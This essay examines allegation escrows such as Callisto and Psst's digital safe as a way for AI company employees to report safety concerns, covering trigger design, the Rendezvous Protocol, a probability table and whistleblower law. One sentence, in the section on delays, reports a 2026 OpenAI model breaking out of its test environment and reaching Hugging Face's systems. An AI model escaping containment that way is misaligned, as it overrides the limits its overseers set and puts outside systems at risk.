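The defense is weaker when the false deposit has no match. If the friend chooses a trigger of two and nothing happens, the harasser learns that nobody else is waiting with that trigger, and the friend's name stays secret. The false deposit also stays in the escrow. When the first real victim makes a deposit with the same trigger, the two match, and the authority receives her account with only a fake one beside it. Ayres and Unkovic wanted the agent to read deposits and hold back suspicious ones partly to prevent this. In a Secure Allegation Escrow, nobody can read a deposit until its release. Callisto's counselors could at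 least examine a match before anyone outside learned of it.

### Letting depositors choose the trigger

Arun and colleagues let each depositor set her own trigger, and the escrow releases a group of matching deposits only if the group is at least as large as every trigger in it. They think a trigger of two suits many cases of sexual misconduct, but someone accusing an employer or a government might not feel safe with one or two others, and might prefer a trigger of 50 or even 5,000.

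Suppose three people accuse the same person, with triggers of 2, 3 and 5. The escrow can't release all three deposits together, because one requires five accusers. It can't release the other two, because one of those requires three. The deposit with a trigger of 2 can't be released alone, so the escrow releases nothing. Then a fourth person makes a deposit with a trigger of 3. The escrow can now release the deposits with triggers of 2, 3 and 3, because a group of three meets all of their triggers. The deposit with a trigger of 5 stays in escrow until there are five accusers in all.

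With a fixed trigger of two, the authority would have heard about this person after the second deposit instead of the fourth. Ayres and Unkovic object to letting depositors choose the trigger for essentially this reason. They argue that cautious people will pick high numbers and many reports will never get out. Each cautious choice also holds back other people's reports, as it did here for the depositor who asked for only one companion. A higher trigger did worse in their simulation, but each simulated professor had at most four victims, while thousands of employees might know about the same misconduct by a company.

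Rajan and colleagues could easily have adapted Callisto's encryption to triggers above two. They kept the trigger at two because they thought it unreasonable to ask someone in distress to pick a number with no good way to choose it.

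## Escrows for whistleblowers at AI companies

Ayres and Unkovic thought allegation escrows could also help employees report wrongdoing by their own employer. Laws against retaliation don't fully protect them, because an employer can punish someone in many ways without admitting it. When officers reported misconduct, the Los Angeles Police Department used to transfer them to posts far from home, a practice known as "freeway therapy". Other whistleblowers lose promotions to equally qualified colleagues, or their coworkers avoid them. Ayres and Unkovic think an escrow would make the worst patterns of retaliation easier to prove, though they don't expect it to stop retaliation.

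Some laws give whistleblowers a reason to hurry. Under the False Claims Act, someone who sues over fraud on the government's behalf can receive up to 30% of the proceeds, but only if nobody has already filed the claim. A whistleblower who leaves her evidence in an escrow could lose that reward to a colleague who goes straight to court. Ayres and Unkovic point out that some people still won't sue alone, because they lack proof or because courts have let defendants bring counterclaims against whistleblowers. AI escrows could face the same problem. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty. If only the first to report could collect it, a whistleblower who waited for a match could lose the money.

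Ayres and Unkovic also suggested an "informant escrow", which would release information to a newspaper instead of an authority. Each source would have some safety in numbers, and the reporter would have more than one source. Of their ideas, this one is closest to what Psst later built.

### Why employees of AI companies hesitate

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of the law, but many of the risks that worry AI employees break no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a June 2024 open letter in which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint and objected to broad confidentiality agreements. One of the thirteen, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company.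 OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

An employee may also see only part of the problem. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that technology companies increasingly restrict who can see what. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025), Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer who co-founded Psst, describes three people at Meta who each knew something about how the company was moderating posts during the war in Gaza. Each was working with a different journalist or civil society group, and the story never came out.

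Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020. In at least 90% of them, the whistleblower understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. That fits Gibson's worry that people who know only one piece of the wrongdoing rarely succeed, although famous cases would probably show this pattern even if that worry were unfounded. Employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases.

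An escrow could bring the pieces together. It does nothing about confidentiality agreements or gaps in the law.

### Psst's digital safe

Gibson, Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras founded Psst in 2024. On January 20, 2025, they opened its "safe" to employees of technology companies and governments. Gibson explains in *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, that the safe is loosely modeled on Callisto Vault.

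Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to use Psst. The site first asks whether she is on a work device or network, which her employer might be monitoring. She can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately, for free, and anonymously if she prefers. Or she can ask Psst to do nothing unless someone else raises a similar concern. According to TIME's description at the launch, she picks her industry, her employer and the subject of her concern from drop-down lists, and Psst's lawyers check for matching deposits.

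If one does, a lawyer contacts her and asks whether she would like advice about going forward with the other depositor. This is the first time she hears from Psst, according to *Psst*, a profile by AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers. Psst puts the two in touch only if both agree. They can then take their information to a journalist, a regulator or a member of Congress, or sue. The trigger is therefore two depositors, but as with Callisto Vault, a match may not lead to a report.

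The safe encrypts deposits, but a Psst lawyer has access to the key, and an adversary could sue to obtain it. Legal privilege should protect the deposits in court, though TIME notes that privilege only works against people who respect legal norms. Gibson accepts these limits and argues that the alternatives are riskier.

In its first year, Psst received about 100 requests for support, including deposits from 55 people in a test version of the safe. Gibson told GIJN that Psst had matched at least one pair of colleagues with similar concerns. One pair would be about 4% of the 55, but comparing that with Callisto's 10% to 15% would be unfair, because most people who came to Psst wanted a lawyer right away and may not have been waiting for a match. Psst doesn't appear to have published later figures or the number of deposits that concern AI.

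Psst's best-known cases don't show its matching in use either. In one, former Microsoft employees disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies while promoting the same technology as a way to cut emissions. Psst was already representing the employees when the safe launched, so they can't have found each other through it. In another, Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, sued Meta for allegedly ignoring security flaws. Psst advised Baig and helped find an employment lawyer.

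### The Rendezvous Protocol

Gibson wants a safe where nobody at Psst, including her, can read a deposit until it has a match. In 2025, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst on tools that would make this possible.

Some escrows let a person prove that she works at a company without giving her name, by using something an employee already has, such as a work email address. The proof isn't perfect, because people who aren't employees sometimes have access to a company's systems. Trapp, an engineer at the lab, expects lawyers or journalists to screen out impostors later.

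The lab also designed the Rendezvous Protocol, which does the matching. It works like this:

1. The engineer labels her report with a company and a type of issue, such as "Company Y, AI safety", and attaches her proof of employment.
2. Her device encrypts the report so that only the intended recipient, such as Psst, can open it.
3. The device splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers that different organizations run.
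4. When enough reports carry the same two labels, each server sends its fragments to the recipient. The recipient chooses how many reports are enough.
5. Once fragments have arrived from enough servers, the recipient puts them together and decrypts the reports.

Suppose there are five servers, and the fragments from any three are enough to reassemble an encrypted report. A single server can't expose a report by releasing its fragments early or block a match by refusing to release them. Three colluding servers could reassemble the report but would still need Psst's key to read it. If Psst colluded with them, it could read a report that had no match.

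The lab also explored running the matching inside secure hardware that keeps the computer's administrator from seeing the data. A depositor could check what software was running before sending anything. She would have to trust the chip makers, some of which have a history of security flaws.

All of this was a prototype when the lab described it, and there is no public sign that the live safe uses it. In August 2025, Psst's staff were still matching deposits by hand, according to Jones. In May 2026, Psst still asked depositors on the safe's front page to answer a few questions so that its legal team would know whether to decrypt their deposits.

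### Five people who know about a fault

As an example with invented numbers, suppose five employees know about a dangerous fault in a model. Without an escrow, each has a 5% chance of reporting the fault directly. When an escrow opens, each has a 20% chance of making a deposit, whether they would otherwise have reported directly or said nothing. That leaves each with a 4% chance of reporting directly and a 76% chance of doing nothing.

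By Ayres and Unkovic's formula, extended to higher triggers, these are the chances that somebody in authority hears about the fault:

| Employees who know | No escrow | Trigger of 2 | Trigger of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 41.3% | 19.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 76.7% | 42.6% |

With five employees and a trigger of two, the escrow nearly doubles the chance of a report. A trigger of four lowers that chance, because four of the five employees almost never all make deposits, and some who would have reported directly use the escrow instead. The higher trigger starts to help only when about ten people know, though nervous employees might well prefer it.

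The calculation assumes that the employees decide independently, that their deposits always match, and that every match leads to a report. All three assumptions are doubtful for an AI company.

### How AI safety reports differ from harassment reports

Two students who accuse the same professor can both name him, but a safety problem may have no single culprit, so Psst has to match by company and subject. If the subject is as broad as "AI safety", an engineer who knows that her company hid a test result could match with someone worried about weak security, though neither would corroborate the other. If subjects are narrower, people reporting the same problem might choose different ones and fail to match. In the example, if two subjects plausibly fit the fault and each depositor is equally likely to choose either, the chance of a report with a trigger of two falls from 41.3% to 32.5%.

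A lawyer who reads the deposits can see that two differently labeled reports describe the same fault, or that two people hold different pieces of one story. The Rendezvous Protocol can't do this, because it compares only the labels. Making the safe more private could therefore make its matches worse. Gibson has sketched a compromise in which a secure language model would compare the deposits, and a lawyer would read them only after a match.

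A depositor is easier to identify if few people know about the problem. If one of the five employees reports the fault anonymously, the company has a one in five chance of guessing who it was. If two report it together, the company has a two in five chance of guessing one of them, so the pair are easier to find, though harder to dismiss as cranks. Gibson told TIME that acting as a group helped the former Microsoft employees because the company couldn't immediately tell where the information had come from. Acting as a group probably works best when many people had access to the information.

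Colleagues also talk to each other. Two engineers on the same team may have read the same memo and discussed it, so their deposits are weaker evidence than two strangers' accounts of the same professor. Colleagues who talk may also not need an escrow to find each other. The thirteen signers of the 2024 letter acted together, although six signed anonymously. An escrow would be more useful to people on separate teams who have no safe way to ask around.

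An employer could probe the escrow fairly easily by having one of its many real employees make a false deposit under a broad label. To stop this, Psst's lawyers would have to spot the false deposit before telling the employee about a match.

Escrows can also delay urgent warnings. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw this. If she had put her warning in an escrow and nobody else had made a matching deposit, it would still have been in the escrow when the model broke out. Delay matters less for misconduct that goes on for years. Among Beri and Baker's cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the median duration was three years.

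An employee who knows of an urgent danger needs someone who will act on a single report. Psst's lawyers offer this to anyone who asks to speak to them immediately. SecureDrop, a system from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, connects anonymous sources with journalists. Beri and Baker propose a government office for AI whistleblowers that would accept anonymous tips. None of these options requires a second person to come forward, so the employee still has to go first.

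### Whether the law protects a deposit

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk from AI. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate. The section's text on FindLaw doesn't mention nonprofits, journalists or outside lawyers. A deposit with Psst therefore doesn't appear to be a protected disclosure under this section, although a later report to the attorney general could be.

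The protection is narrow in other ways. It covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read that phrase. The risk must be of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't count. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself, and contractors are generally left out. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

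A match might still help someone qualify. SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, and an engineer who has seen only one worrying test result may not have it. If a colleague's deposit supplies the missing evidence, and a lawyer explains what the law covers, she could be in a much stronger position when she goes to the attorney general.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who reported and, in most cases, share the reports with its directors every quarter. Employees could use this channel instead of an escrow. An internal report reaches the company immediately, which is better in an emergency, but the employee again has to report alone.

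The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. It would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law. But the outside recipients it lists are regulators, the attorney general, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress. AIWI wants the bill to protect public disclosure too, where other reporting has failed or the danger is imminent. In August 2026, the act's supporters were trying to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defense bill.

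If two depositors used Psst's lawyers to approach a regulator, the federal bill would probably protect them. It would be less likely to protect them if they went to a journalist, another option Psst offers. A depositor whose report was never matched would have the weakest case, because no protected recipient would have received her report. Ayres and Unkovic's design avoids part of this problem by sending every match to an authority.

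Depositors also risk being fired for breaking company rules. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The researchers deny this and say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article co-written with Psst's Scorah, says that one of them had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. None of the public accounts involves an escrow, but an employer that objected to contact with an outside evaluator might also object to an employee giving confidential information to Psst. Attorney-client privilege limits what a court can make Psst reveal, but it doesn't by itself protect the depositor's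 job.
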